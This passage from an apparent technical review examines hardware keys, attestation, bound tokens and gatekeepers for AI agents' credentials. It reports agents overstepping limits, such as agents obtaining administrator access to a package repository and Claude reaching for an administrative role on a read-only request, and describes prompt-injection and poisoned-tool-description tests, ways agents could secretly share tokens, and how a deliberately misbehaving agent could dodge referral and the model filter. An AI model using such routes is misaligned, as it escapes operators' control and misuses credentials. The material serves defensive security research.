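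They then tested the design with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol or proves that none exists in the model. It proved that an attacker who fully controls the ordinary accounts could never obtain the protected keys, however many users, keys and sessions there were. The proof covers only keys generated inside the module, not imported ones. The model includes wrapping and symmetric encryption, where one key both encrypts and decrypts, but no signing commands. It also assumes that the security officer and key managers follow the rules and that no attacker has their logins. This may not hold in practice, since OpenAI's agents obtained administrator access to a package repository several times in 2026.

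The guarantee covers only the key's secrecy. An attacker with an ordinary account could still use the module to sign anything the account permits.

### How attestation works

A signature doesn't show whether the signing key was in hardware or in a file. A relying party that cares about this needs attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about where a key was made or what code is running. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes the standard roles, in which the machine being examined is the attester and a verifier checks its evidence for the relying party.

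Suppose a company runs its release-signing program in a protected virtual machine in the cloud, and keeps the signing key in a key service until the machine has proved what it is running. The exchange could go as follows:

1. The key service sends the virtual machine a nonce.
2. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair and asks the processor for a report. The report contains a measurement m (a digest of the memory the virtual machine started with), the firmware version v, the nonce and a digest of the temporary public key Q. The processor signs all of this with its attestation key.
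3. The verifier checks the signature through a chain of certificates that leads back to the processor's manufacturer. It then compares m and v with a list of approved values, and confirms that the nonce is fresh.
4. The verifier reports the result to the key service. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the signing key with Q and sends it. Only the virtual machine has the other half of the temporary pair, so only it can decrypt the signing key.

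In the notation used earlier, where AK is the attestation key:

E = (m, v, nonce, Hash(Q)); s = Sign(AK, E)

The released key has the same weakness as any imported key, because the key service still has a copy. The virtual machine could instead generate its own signing key and put the public half in the report. The registry would then have to accept a new public key each time the machine started afresh, but no other party would have held the signing key.

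According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026), an AMD attestation report contains a measurement of the virtual machine's initial memory. An agent can later write and run a new program without changing this measurement. Attestation is therefore more informative about a small signing program that never changes than about an agent.

A client can also verify one machine and end up connected to another. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), a team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the encrypted connection, and none prevented this. The problem affected Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp. Sakurai argues, however, that the stronger methods fail only if a private key leaks from the TEE, which would take a physical attack. Sakurai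 sets aside software flaws, which other researchers had used earlier in 2026 to forge the attestation reports themselves.

### The Agent Authenticator

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator would combine hardware-held keys and attestation in a login system for agents. Each agent would have a separate key for each service it uses, so its GitHub key would not work at npm, and GitHub could revoke it without affecting the developer's login or any other agent. The service would learn how well the hardware protects the key from one of four assurance levels:

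| Level | Where the key is |
|---|---|
| AL0 | In software |
| AL1 | In an operating system's key store without hardware isolation, or the agent has only a cloud identity |
| AL2 | In dedicated hardware such as a TPM or secure enclave, with the agent's software outside |
| AL3 | In a TEE that also isolates the agent's code, with attestation of the runtime |

A package registry could then require AL2 for publishing without having to understand each manufacturer's attestation format.

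Every signature would cover the address of the service that requested it, called the origin. The runtime reads the origin from the live connection, and the model cannot change it. If the agent tries to log in to a phishing page, the authenticator finds no key for that address and signs nothing. This seems better than relying on the model's judgement, given the leak rates Ahmed and colleagues found.

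The developer would set the limits in a mandate, a statement signed with the developer's own passkey. It specifies the agent's key, the permitted services and actions, the actions that need fresh approval, and an expiry date. The authenticator checks the mandate before signing, and the service checks it again. If the release agent tries to publish a release and the mandate requires approval, the authenticator sends a summary of that release to the developer's phone. The approval covers only that release. The service then uses a method called DPoP to issue a short-lived token that works only with the agent's key.

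The authenticator would also record every request it signed or refused in a chained log like CapSeal's. Each signature would include the latest value in the chain, so the services would have evidence if someone later altered the log. An administrator could stop the authenticator, but this would leave a visible gap.

Nobody has fully implemented the design, and Ganesan reports no measurements or formal proof. He judges qualitatively that it would have blocked three of the five incidents he reviews, including Nx and Shai-Hulud, and contained the other two. His judgement about Shai-Hulud depends partly on a person approving every release, which could have limited the worm without new hardware if the approver had noticed something wrong. Some services would not support the new protocol, so the authenticator would still have to get ordinary tokens for them through a broker.

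Ganesan writes that keys never leave secure hardware, but also that the cloud version releases them to environments that pass attestation. The paper is unclear about what "release" means. If it means sending the key itself, the sender has had a copy. Both statements can be true if it means permission to use a key that stays where it is.

### Attacks on TEEs since 2025

AL3 is only as reliable as the attestation behind it. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that used an interposer, a small circuit placed between a server's processor and its memory. Intel acknowledged that two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, could expose the attestation keys of SGX, its TEE for protecting individual programs. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop Battering RAM, says that the device costs under 50 euros and that the attack leaves no trace and needs only limited access to the motherboard,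 which maintenance staff might have.

The third attack, *TEE.fail*, worked on newer servers with DDR5 memory. It required physical access and control of the operating system's kernel. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built their equipment for less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of $170,000. They extracted a key from fully updated Intel machines that let them sign false attestation reports for both SGX and TDX, Intel's TEE for whole virtual machines. With those reports, they passed Nvidia's attestation while running the work outside any TEE. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on an AMD processor, which is where an agent's own signing key could be held.

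Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) reaffirms that such physical attacks are out of scope for its products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigation. Both companies had stated these limits before the attacks, so they had not promised customers this protection. But Chuang and colleagues found services that needed it because they used TEEs to avoid trusting whoever ran the machine.

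In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described another physical attack, which forged attestation reports on Intel TDX by making a server treat old memory contents as current. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the device used cost under $200 and that the attacker needed both brief physical access and control of the server's software. The attack had a more limited effect on AMD's SEV-SNP, which also protects whole virtual machines. Intel and AMD again replied that the attack was outside their threat models.

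Several attacks on SEV-SNP needed no physical access. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* describes how a malicious cloud host could read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports. AMD accepted this one as a vulnerability and listed firmware updates for three processor generations. XCA's *Mior* (2026) reports another software-only attack with similar results. Software-only attacks are harder to excuse than the interposer attacks, because a TEE is supposed to protect its contents from the host.

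Shen and Qin went further on Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD derives attestation keys from a chain of secret seeds, one for each firmware version:

seedᵢ₋₁ = Hash(seedᵢ)

A processor can calculate the seeds for firmware versions older than the one it is running, but not for newer ones. An attacker who breaks old firmware therefore shouldn't be able to forge a report that appears to come from an updated machine. Shen and Qin extracted the root seed, from which every version's key can be derived, so they could forge reports for any version. The attack required full control of the host and its firmware. AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depended on a vulnerability it had already disclosed.

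A stolen attestation key is dangerous in much the same way as a stolen issuer key, because the thief can create new evidence that verifiers accept. In the cloud example above, an attacker could use a forged report to get the release-signing key from the key service. The forgery would not expose a signing key that is already in a separate TPM or HSM. But Ganesan's scale ranks a TEE above a TPM, because a TEE can also isolate the agent's code. That order may be wrong for an operator who mainly worries about someone copying the key, though TPMs have their own weaknesses. Sakurai cites TPM-Fail, a 2020 attack on TPMs that required no physical access.

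Software updates can't fix the memory encryption on existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the encryption engine this way, and Sakurai thinks waiting for new hardware is unrealistic as of 2026. Some TEE operators have instead begun to check where a machine is, or who owns it. In Sakurai's system, an organisation signs the unique identifier of each processor it controls, and the verifier compares the signed identifier with the one in the attestation evidence. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) describes a similar Intel scheme that binds a platform to a named owner.

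An ownership check would make an interposer attack much harder for outsiders, who would need to get inside a guarded data centre. It would not protect against a dishonest owner, or against an intruder who attacked the owner's machines through software. Customers would also have to trust the data centre's operator again, and many of them had adopted TEEs to avoid doing so.

### Which program asked for the signature

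Even a module that nobody can break has to accept requests from software. If the developer's account can use a laptop's TPM, so can any program running under that account, including the release agent, a test script the agent runs and a malicious package. Attestation can prove that the key is in the TPM, but Ganesan acknowledges that on most desktop systems it cannot prove which of these programs asked for a signature.

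Ganesan's software check on which program launched which should exclude a malicious program that the developer started separately. A malicious package that the agent installed is harder to exclude, because it descends from the agent and his design counts it as part of the agent. Ganesan suggests studying lightweight virtual machines, each with its own attestation. The attestations could show which virtual machine sent a request, but the agent and everything it ran inside that machine would still share one identity.

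## Short-lived tokens and tokens bound to a key

A hardware module can protect the key an agent logs in with, but after login the service often issues a bearer token, which the agent can copy. The issuer can limit how long copies work by giving the token a short expiry. It can also bind the token to a signing key, so that only whoever can sign with that key can use the token.

### The cost of unused validity

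Suppose an agent takes 2 minutes to test a package, using a repository token that lasts 15 minutes. For the remaining 13 minutes, the token is useful only to a thief. Artis (2026), in *AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards*, adds up this unused time for 100 agents that each complete 1,000 such tasks a day:

100,000 tasks × 13 minutes ≈ 21,700 token-hours a day

A hundred agents couldn't finish 100,000 two-minute tasks in a day, because each agent's share of 1,000 tasks would take over 33 hours. It would take about 139 agents working without a break. But the total is right for 100,000 tasks, however many agents share them. At any moment, about 900 tokens would still be valid for tasks that had already finished.

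Artis is promoting his own design, in which a broker issues a token for each task with a default life of 5 minutes. He claims that tokens that expire on completion would reduce the unused time to nearly zero. A five-minute token for a two-minute task still leaves 3 minutes unused, or 5,000 token-hours a day. To get near zero, the broker would have to cancel each token when its task ended, and relying parties would have to learn of the cancellation quickly.

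A thief can also do a lot in a short time. At 10 requests a second, one stolen token allows 7,800 requests in 13 minutes, or 1,800 in 3 minutes. Sometimes one request is enough, as when OpenAI's agents used an administrator token to create a lasting account.

### Renewal

Some tasks take longer than an access token lasts, so OAuth lets an issuer supply a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the agent's software uses to get new access tokens. The access token's expiry doesn't limit a thief who can use the refresh token or any other credential for getting new tokens, such as the key the agent logs in with.

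In Artis's design, the broker limits the number of renewals, records each one and never widens the token's scope. If a token lasts L minutes and the broker allows r renewals, access ends after at most (r + 1) × L minutes. For example, a five-minute token with eleven renewals gives access for at most an hour. This limit works only if the agent can't start again with a new token. In Artis's design, the orchestrator, which is the program that launches the agents, requests the first token for each task.

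The issuer can also refuse to renew a credential. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by staff of six companies including OpenAI and Amazon, suggests checking the condition of the agent and its machine at each renewal. If the issuer knows that the operator has shut the agent down, it can then refuse to renew the credential for a thief. But if the issuer fails, agents with five-minute tokens will stop working within five minutes.

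### How DPoP works

Key binding protects a token that has leaked but has not yet expired. The method that Ganesan's design uses, DPoP, is a published standard, which Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023) set out in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. It works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a signing key d and a public key Q. When it requests a token, it sends Q with a signed proof that it can use d.
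2. The issuer checks the proof and puts a digest of Q, called the thumbprint, in the token T.
3. For every request to a service, the software signs a new proof and sends it with T and Q.
4. The service checks both the token and the proof before acting.

In symbols:

thumbprint in T = Hash(Q)

proof = Sign(d, (method, address, time, identifier, Hash(T), nonce))

The method is the type of web request, such as GET or POST. The identifier is unique to each proof. The nonce is optional, but a service that has supplied one must reject proofs without it.

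The service first checks T's issuer, scope and expiry as usual. It then verifies the proof's signature with Q and confirms that Hash(Q) matches the thumbprint, so a thief can't substitute another key. It also confirms that the proof refers to this token and to the request's method and address, is recent, and contains the correct nonce if one is required. The standard lists twelve checks in all, and most of the others concern format.

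Someone who captures a proof can repeat the request until the proof is too old. A service can prevent this by recording the identifier of each proof it receives, though this is difficult if several servers handle the same address without sharing records. Like the signatures on ChatGPT's web requests, the proof doesn't cover the body, so an attacker could also reuse it with different content. HTTPS should prevent capture in transit, but a proxy that decrypts traffic could still capture the proof. Kasselman and colleagues describe an alternative in which the signature also covers a digest of the content.

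Binding has no effect at a service that doesn't check it. A service that supports only bearer tokens will probably ignore the thumbprint and accept T from anyone. An issuer can still protect renewal by binding the refresh token, because it checks that token itself. Fett and colleagues require this for client software that has no login of its own. Other clients have to log in to renew, so their refresh tokens are already tied to them.

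### Mutual TLS

TLS is the encryption behind HTTPS. Normally only the server presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS the client also presents one and proves it can use the matching signing key. Under RFC 8705, the OAuth standard for this method, the issuer puts a digest of the client's certificate in the token. The service then checks that the digest matches the certificate on the current connection.

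The client signs once per connection rather than once per request, and the connection protects each entire request, including the body. Nobody can prepare the signature in advance because it covers new random values from both sides.

However, many services use a proxy or load balancer that ends the client's encrypted connection and opens another, so the service can't check the client's certificate directly. A DPoP proof is part of the request, so the proxy can pass it on. Fett and colleagues also mention that client certificates are awkward to use in browsers.

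Once a connection is open, it doesn't use the client's signing key again. Nguyen-Huu, Nikitin and O'Leary (2026) point out in *Condition-Bounded Credentials for Workload and Agent Identity* that the connection can therefore continue after the key becomes unusable. An operator who wants to cut an agent off promptly has to limit how long connections last or close them some other way.

### What another agent can do with a bound token

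Suppose agent A has a key-bound token and agent B wants to use it. If A copies only the token to B, services that check the binding will reject B's requests. If A also copies the key, B can make valid proofs and use the token despite the binding. Storing the key in hardware can prevent A from copying it.

A can also keep the key and make proofs for B. Unless the service requires a nonce, A can date these proofs in the future. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who makes proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine, avoiding the bank's audit controls. Each proof works for one token, method and address, so A has to predict which requests B will make. If the service rejects repeated proofs, B needs a new one for each request. A could sign 7,800 proofs in seconds with a key held in software, and B could keep using them after the operator shut A down.

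A nonce prevents this if nobody can predict it and the service changes it often. If the service accepts each nonce for 30 seconds, proofs made in advance last no longer than that. A can still sign B's requests as they arise, but only while A is running.

| What B has | Bearer token | DPoP without a nonce | DPoP with a changing nonce | Mutual TLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The token | Full use until expiry | No use | No use | No use |
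| The token and the key | Full use until expiry | Full use until expiry | Full use until expiry | Full use until expiry |
| The token and A's signatures | Signatures unnecessary | Use of prepared proofs until expiry, even if A stops | Use while A keeps signing | Use of a connection A has signed for, until it closes or the token expires |

The table assumes that B cannot renew the token.

A might also obtain a token bound to B's key. B would make a proof addressed to the issuer, and A would include it in its own token request. Fett and colleagues note that DPoP doesn't cryptographically tie the proof to the client's login, so another party could have made the proof. An issuer that accepted it would issue a token with A's permissions that B could use without further help. The issuer can prevent this by accepting only a key it has registered for A.

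### Token exchange between a parent and a subagent

Agents often have good reasons to share access, and token exchange (RFC 8693) lets them do so through the issuer. Suppose a developer asks a release agent to publish a package. The release agent starts a test agent, which needs to read the code but not publish anything.

The release agent sends the issuer two credentials. Its own token is the subject token, which identifies the developer as the person the agents are working for. The test agent's credential is the actor token, which identifies the agent that will do the work. The release agent asks for permission to read the repository for five minutes. If the issuer agrees, it creates a new token:

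| | Release agent's token | Test agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The developer | The developer |
| Current actor | Release agent | Test agent |
| Previous actor | None | Release agent |
| Permissions | Read code, publish package | Read code |
| Expires | 12:30 | 12:05 |
| Bound to | Release agent's key | Test agent's key |

An issuer that wants authority to narrow at each step can apply two rules:

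child's permissions = parent's permissions ∩ permissions requested ∩ permissions allowed for the child

child's expiry ≤ parent's expiry

The symbol ∩ means that only permissions in all three sets remain. If the test agent starts a third agent, the same rules apply, so the third agent can't get permission to publish. Token exchange leaves the issuer to apply these rules, and a service that receives the token has to trust that the issuer did. *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains* (Asor, 2026) proposes tokens that would let a service check how each step narrowed the permissions, without contacting the issuer. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes adding a verifiable record of the whole chain to the token.

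With the exchanged token, the repository can log both the test agent and the developer, and the operator can cancel the test agent's access without stopping the release.

Agents that are not parent and child can use the same method. A coding agent that needs to publish could ask the issuer for a token naming it as the actor, and the issuer could refuse if nobody had reviewed the code. Two agents that expected a refusal could still try to secretly share a token or signatures. But if authorised sharing goes through the issuer, operators can bind every token to a key without disrupting legitimate work. A token that arrives with the wrong key is then worth investigating.

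Kasselman and colleagues similarly advise tools to exchange an agent's token for a new one instead of forwarding it to other services. Within a service made of several programs, they recommend transaction tokens, which are tied to the details of one operation. For example, someone who found a transaction token for a £20 payment in a crash report couldn't use it to pay £2,000.

### How long revocation takes

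A service can check a JWT offline, using the issuer's published keys. This is fast and works while the issuer is unavailable, but a token that the issuer has cancelled keeps working until it expires. The service can instead query the issuer to check whether each token is still active, which OAuth calls introspection. A cancelled token then keeps working for roughly as long as the service reuses old answers, but the service depends on the issuer being available.

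At 10 requests a second, the longest delays would allow:

| How the service learns of revocation | Longest delay | Requests after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't, and the 15-minute token expires | 15 minutes | 9,000 |
| It doesn't, and the 5-minute token expires | 5 minutes | 3,000 |
| A notice arrives within 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 300 |
| It asks the issuer and reuses answers for 10 seconds | About 10 seconds | About 100 |

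The 30-second figure is the limit in Artis's design, for which he reports no measurements. His broker could revoke one token, all of an agent's tokens, all tokens for a task or a whole chain of delegation. He also says that services could verify a chain offline, but they would then detect revoked tokens only if they received revocation notices and checked each token against them. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework already provides a way to send such notices, and Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services discard cached tokens when they receive one.

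Kasselman and colleagues also describe short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. This is reasonable if the issuer stops renewing them and the operator can accept the delay until they expire. Cancelling a parent agent's token may not cancel its subagents' tokens, but in the example above, all access still ends by 12:30 because no child token can outlast its parent. Without that rule, agents could exchange each token just before it expired and keep their access indefinitely.

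The operator also has to notice the problem. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials nine days after they first became administrators of its package repository, so another 15 minutes would have made little difference.

### Credentials without an expiry date

Nguyen-Huu and colleagues argue that operators replace keys frequently because someone might copy them. If the key can't leave its hardware, and the hardware will use it only while the machine meets set conditions, they see no need for a fixed expiry. When a condition fails, the hardware stops signing, so the operator doesn't have to send a revocation notice. The method can therefore work on machines that are rarely online.

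But an agent can misuse its key while the machine meets every condition. The operator may also withdraw the agent's permission to publish for reasons the machine can't detect. In that case, Nguyen-Huu and colleagues rely on an external signal. For agents that work while their user is away, they allow advance authorisation for a limited period, which brings back a form of expiry. Expiry is therefore useful even when nobody can copy the key.

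They also exclude very short-lived workloads without their own hardware, which would rule out many subagents. Virtual machines need extra protection, because a snapshot can include the virtual TPM and its keys. A restored copy of the machine could then sign with the same key.

### Standards for agents in October 2026

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has published DPoP, mutual TLS binding and token exchange. The specifications written for agents are mostly still drafts, although companies already use one of them:

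| Specification | Status | Use |
|---|---|---|
| DPoP, mutual TLS binding, token exchange | Published IETF standards | Available now, where services support them |
| AIMS | Draft adopted by an IETF working group | Guidance on combining existing standards |
| Identity assertion grant | IETF working-group draft | Already in use by identity providers |
| Condition-bounded credentials | Individual draft from one company, WinMagic | Proposal |
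| Model Context Protocol authorisation | Part of the protocol | In use, with bearer tokens by default |

Kasselman and colleagues describe a model called the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS). The IETF's working group on workload identity has adopted their draft and replaced it with its own version. The July text requires every agent to have one unique identifier and a credential that is tied to a key and has an expiry time. It recommends short lifetimes, treats hardware protection as optional and forbids giving the AI model access to credentials. Some of the documents it builds on are also unfinished. In July, IETF slides listed the group's workload credentials draft as in last call and its mutual TLS and proof-token drafts at earlier stages.

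The IETF's *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (2026) covers access across several applications in a company. An agent sends the company's identity provider evidence that an employee has logged in and asks for access to, say, the issue tracker. The provider applies the company's rules and returns a signed grant, which the agent exchanges for an access token from the tracker's issuer. Ganesan reports that identity providers have adopted this method for agents and that the Model Context Protocol uses it for company-managed access. The method lets administrators control which applications an agent can reach, but Ganesan notes that it provides no evidence about the agent's key or where the agent is running.

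The Model Context Protocol's authorisation system is based on OAuth. According to Ganesan, its tokens are bearer tokens by default, and the protocol doesn't specify where the client should keep its keys. He lists DPoP as an extension, so an operator who wants tokens bound to a key has to choose client and server software that supports it.

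## When an agent can use a key but not copy it

A hardware module that accepts every request from the release agent will sign a package containing malware just as it would sign one the developer has reviewed.

### Signing oracles

A signing oracle is a device or service that signs whatever an authorised caller sends it. In the notation of *Liquefaction*, Γ is 1 for every message from that caller.

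Adobe's signing service worked this way in 2012, when intruders took over a server that the company used to build software. The signing key was in an HSM, and the server could only request signatures. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Adobe certification revocation for October 4th* quotes Adobe's finding that nobody had extracted the key. Instead, according to a statement in SiliconANGLE (2012), the intruders requested signatures on malicious programs through the same protocol that Adobe used for its own software. Adobe (2012) revoked the certificate for all code signed after 10 July and issued updates to the affected products under a new certificate, so customers had to update genuine software even though the key had never left the hardware.

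Programs that hold SSH keys have the same weakness. They sign login requests for other software on the machine, and anything that can contact them can usually get a signature. In *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, the internet standard for these programs, Damien Miller writes that they should prevent an attacker from copying the keys but may not prevent "stealing use of those keys". Under the standard, a user can have the program delete a key after a set time or ask for confirmation before each signature.

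### The confused deputy

An attacker who can't reach the module may be able to trick a program that can into misusing its access. Such a program is called a confused deputy. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes the original case, which involved a compiler on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file for its debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write there, even though the user did not.

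Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to indicate which it was using. He proposed using a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The user would have had to supply a capability for the output file, and would not have had one for the billing file.

The problem is harder with a language model. *Silent Egress* (2026) points out that an agent can know whom it serves and still be wrong about what that person wants, because it can't reliably distinguish the user's request from instructions in a web page. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains a request for a payment. The agent passes that request to a finance subagent without adding that the task was read-only, and the subagent pays with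 a valid credential. The payment service can identify the caller, but not the email that prompted the call.

*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat separately from token theft because the agent is authorised and only the use is unintended. Binding the payment token to a key in hardware would not have helped. A read-only token would have prevented the payment, but a release agent needs permission to sign, so something has to distinguish the right package from the wrong one.

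### Five layers in front of the key

Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, built a gatekeeper program that checks an agent's signing requests before they reach the hardware. Both work at a Huawei security laboratory in Helsinki. Their design has five layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 1. Identity | Gives sessions only to agents that the operator has registered |
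| 2. Session | Ties each session to one agent, an expiry time, a maximum number of signatures and the user's exact request |
| 3. Fixed rules | Checks the tool, the number of signatures so far, the document's hash and whether the agent has fetched outside material |
| 4. Model-based filter | Uses a second language model to judge whether the request matches what the user asked for, and refers some requests to a person |
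| 5. Hardware | Signs without revealing the key |

The most important check is payload commitment, in layer 3. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator computes a hash of the document to be signed and registers it with the gatekeeper:

H₀ = SHA-256(approved document)

sign m only if SHA-256(m) = H₀

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and nobody can feasibly find a different document with the same hash. The agent has no access to the function that registers H₀, so an injected instruction can't change H₀. Each session holds only one hash, and a new one replaces it, so an earlier document's hash can't authorise a later signature. This is close to Hardy's remedy, because the hash both identifies the document and permits the signature.

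Payload commitment requires the operator to know the exact content in advance. The hash is available if the developer has approved a patch and wants the agent only to apply it, but not if the agent still has to find the bug and write the patch. A login challenge can't have a committed hash either, because the nonce doesn't exist until the service sends it. Even a Git commit record includes a time that nobody knows beforehand, so Sambrook and Sovio's prototype signs a simplified version of the commit, which Git's own tools can't yet verify.

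The gatekeeper also enforces a signing quota, which was set to 15 signatures per session in the attack tests. Sessions expire after five minutes. It blocked all 20 direct attempts to exceed a quota, and another 60 attempts to replay, forge or alter a session also failed. A quota limits bulk misuse, such as preparing thousands of DPoP proofs for another agent. It does less to protect a package registry, where a single signature on a malicious release may be enough to cause harm. The design also starts a new session with each turn of the conversation, so ten turns would allow 150 signatures.

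### Tests with misled agents

Sambrook and Sovio gave agents three tasks that involved signing a contract, and planted instructions with one of four goals. Two goals were to get a different document signed, one was to get another document signed before the main task, and one was to make the agent reveal the private key. They ran each of the 12 combinations of task and goal four times with each of three models, both with and without the protections, for 144 runs in each condition. In the protected runs, the test program committed the contract's hash in advance.

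They used two baselines to test separately where the key is stored and who may use it. For the signing goals, the unprotected agent used the same keystore with the gatekeeper's checks switched off. Any successful attack would show that keeping the key in the keystore does not prevent misuse. For the goal of revealing the key, the unprotected agent had a tool that could read an ordinary key file. This tested whether moving the key out of the file system prevents theft.

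| Attacker's goal | Runs in each condition | Success without protection | Success with protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document | 72 | 22.2% | 0% |
| Sign another document before the task | 36 | 5.6% | 0% |
| Reveal the private key | 36 | 22.2% | 0% |
| All | 144 | 18.1% | 0% |

The 18.1% combines both baselines. In the runs where the key was in the keystore, the unprotected agents signed the wrong document in 18 of 108, or 16.7%, which suggests that a hardware module would not solve the problem by itself.

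The models failed in different ways. Qwen2.5-72B signed a different document in 11 of 24 runs but never revealed the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed a different document in only 1 of 24 runs but revealed the key in 6 of 12. An operator who tested only one of these attacks could have badly misjudged either model.

With no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval that Sambrook and Sovio use is

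z² / (n + z²), where z = 1.96

For n = 144 this gives 2.6%. But the hash check is a fixed rule, so the signing attacks had to fail if the code was correct, and the runs mainly test the code. Key theft failed because the protected agent had no key file to read.

In another set of tests, the hostile instructions were in the descriptions of the agent's tools, as could happen if someone took over an MCP server. With three descriptions written specifically for the signing tools, the attack succeeded in all nine runs with gpt-oss-120b, eight of nine with DeepSeek and none with Qwen. It never succeeded with a committed hash, and the hash check works the same way however the instructions reach the agent.

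The gatekeeper also has to allow legitimate signatures. Three models were each given four harmless tasks, with and without protection. One model declined two tasks in both conditions, and the other 20 attempts all succeeded. Only ten of those were with protection, so by the same formula the gatekeeper could block up to about 28% of legitimate requests.

### Signing without a commitment

When a user asks an agent to go through an inbox and sign whatever needs signing, the operator can't commit to a particular document, so the gatekeeper refers every signing request to a person. Without protection, the attack succeeded in 86.7% of runs with gpt-oss-120b and 100% with DeepSeek, with 30 runs for each model. It never succeeded with the referral rule.

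The model-based filter approved all 264 signing calls, so only the rule that a person must confirm the request prevented the signatures. However, no person took part in the tests. During the attacks, nobody answered within the time limit, and the gatekeeper counted this as a refusal. In the harmless version of the inbox task, the test program approved the requests automatically. The tests therefore show that the gatekeeper waits for an answer, but provide no evidence on whether a person would give the right one.

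Sambrook and Sovio also tested the filter alone, with the hash check and the referral rule switched off. When the user had named a document and the attacker substituted one with an unrelated name, the filter cut the attack's success rate from 90% to zero with both models. When the substitute had a plausible name, the filter blocked none of 60 attempts. It also failed when the user hadn't named a document, because it had nothing to compare the request with.

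The filter receives the file's name, size and part of its hash, but never its contents. Sambrook and Sovio designed it this way so that instructions hidden in a document couldn't influence it. The drawback is that its decisions are based largely on a file name that the agent supplies. They conclude that no guarantee should depend on the filter, and keep it only to spare the operator some interruptions.

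### How far the results apply

The 144 protected runs cover only 12 distinct scenarios. Repeating a scenario with the same model and settings adds less information than a new scenario would, so the 2.6% bound is probably too optimistic for new attacks. The baseline rates are also a poor guide to ordinary agents, because Sambrook and Sovio chose models that follow injected instructions and told them to obey all instructions. They excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, which followed the attack in only one of 48 runs, because its own refusals would have hidden the gatekeeper's effect.

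Most of the tests used SoftHSM, a program that imitates an HSM and has no tamper resistance. The software also passed its ordinary tests on a physical TPM, but Sambrook and Sovio didn't repeat the attacks there. The difference between SoftHSM and a physical device matters little for the hash check, which runs before the request reaches the hardware, but it matters more for speed. When 20 agents used the physical TPM at once, 67 of 100 signing requests failed because sessions expired while requests were waiting.

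The agents in these tests could read files, fetch web pages and request signatures, but unlike a coding agent, they couldn't run commands. Sambrook and Sovio warn that if the same key is also available to the machine's ordinary Git and SSH tools, an agent with a shell can get signatures without passing any of the first four layers. The operator therefore has to give those tools a separate key and keep it away from the agent. The design also depends on an uncompromised operating system, because an attacker with full control of the host could alter the gatekeeper or send requests directly to the module.

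### Agents that misuse a key by choice

An attacker misled Sambrook and Sovio's agents into doing something wrong. An agent may also misuse a key to finish its task or pursue some other goal, as OpenAI's agents did with other people's credentials in 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a milder example from everyday work and doesn't mention an attacker. The request was for read-only access to billing data, but Claude tried to use a role with full administrative control.

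The hash check should work equally well whether the agent substitutes a document by choice or because of a planted instruction, since it only compares the document with the one the operator approved. The same is true of any check on the content being signed, provided that the agent can't alter the check or get to the key another way. An agent acting by choice may look more persistently for another way than one following a planted instruction.

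A content check doesn't always require the operator to know the exact document in advance. *SSH agent restriction* (Miller) describes a 2022 feature that lets a user limit a key to certain servers. The program that holds the key reads each login request, finds the server's public key in it and refuses if the server isn't on the list. This doesn't work for signing Git commits, because they don't name a server. A package registry's signing request might include the package name and version, in which case the program could refuse to sign for any package except the approved one.

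Checks on intent try to establish why the agent made the request or whether the user would have wanted it. These are less likely to work against an agent that misuses a key by choice:

| Check | What it examines | Does it depend on why the agent acted? |
|---|---|---|
| Payload commitment | The exact document | No |
| Destination or package limit | Named fields in the message | No |
| Signing quota | The number of signatures | No |
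| Record of outside material | Whether the agent has fetched a web page | Yes, it looks for one possible cause |
| Model-based filter | Whether the request seems to fit the user's words | Yes |
| Human approval | Whatever the prompt shows, and what the person infers from it | Usually |

For example, the gatekeeper refers a request to a person if the agent has fetched a web page, since the page might contain hostile instructions. An agent acting on its own initiative doesn't need to fetch a page, so it can avoid this referral. It can also use the user's request to choose a suitable file name, which was enough to get past the filter.

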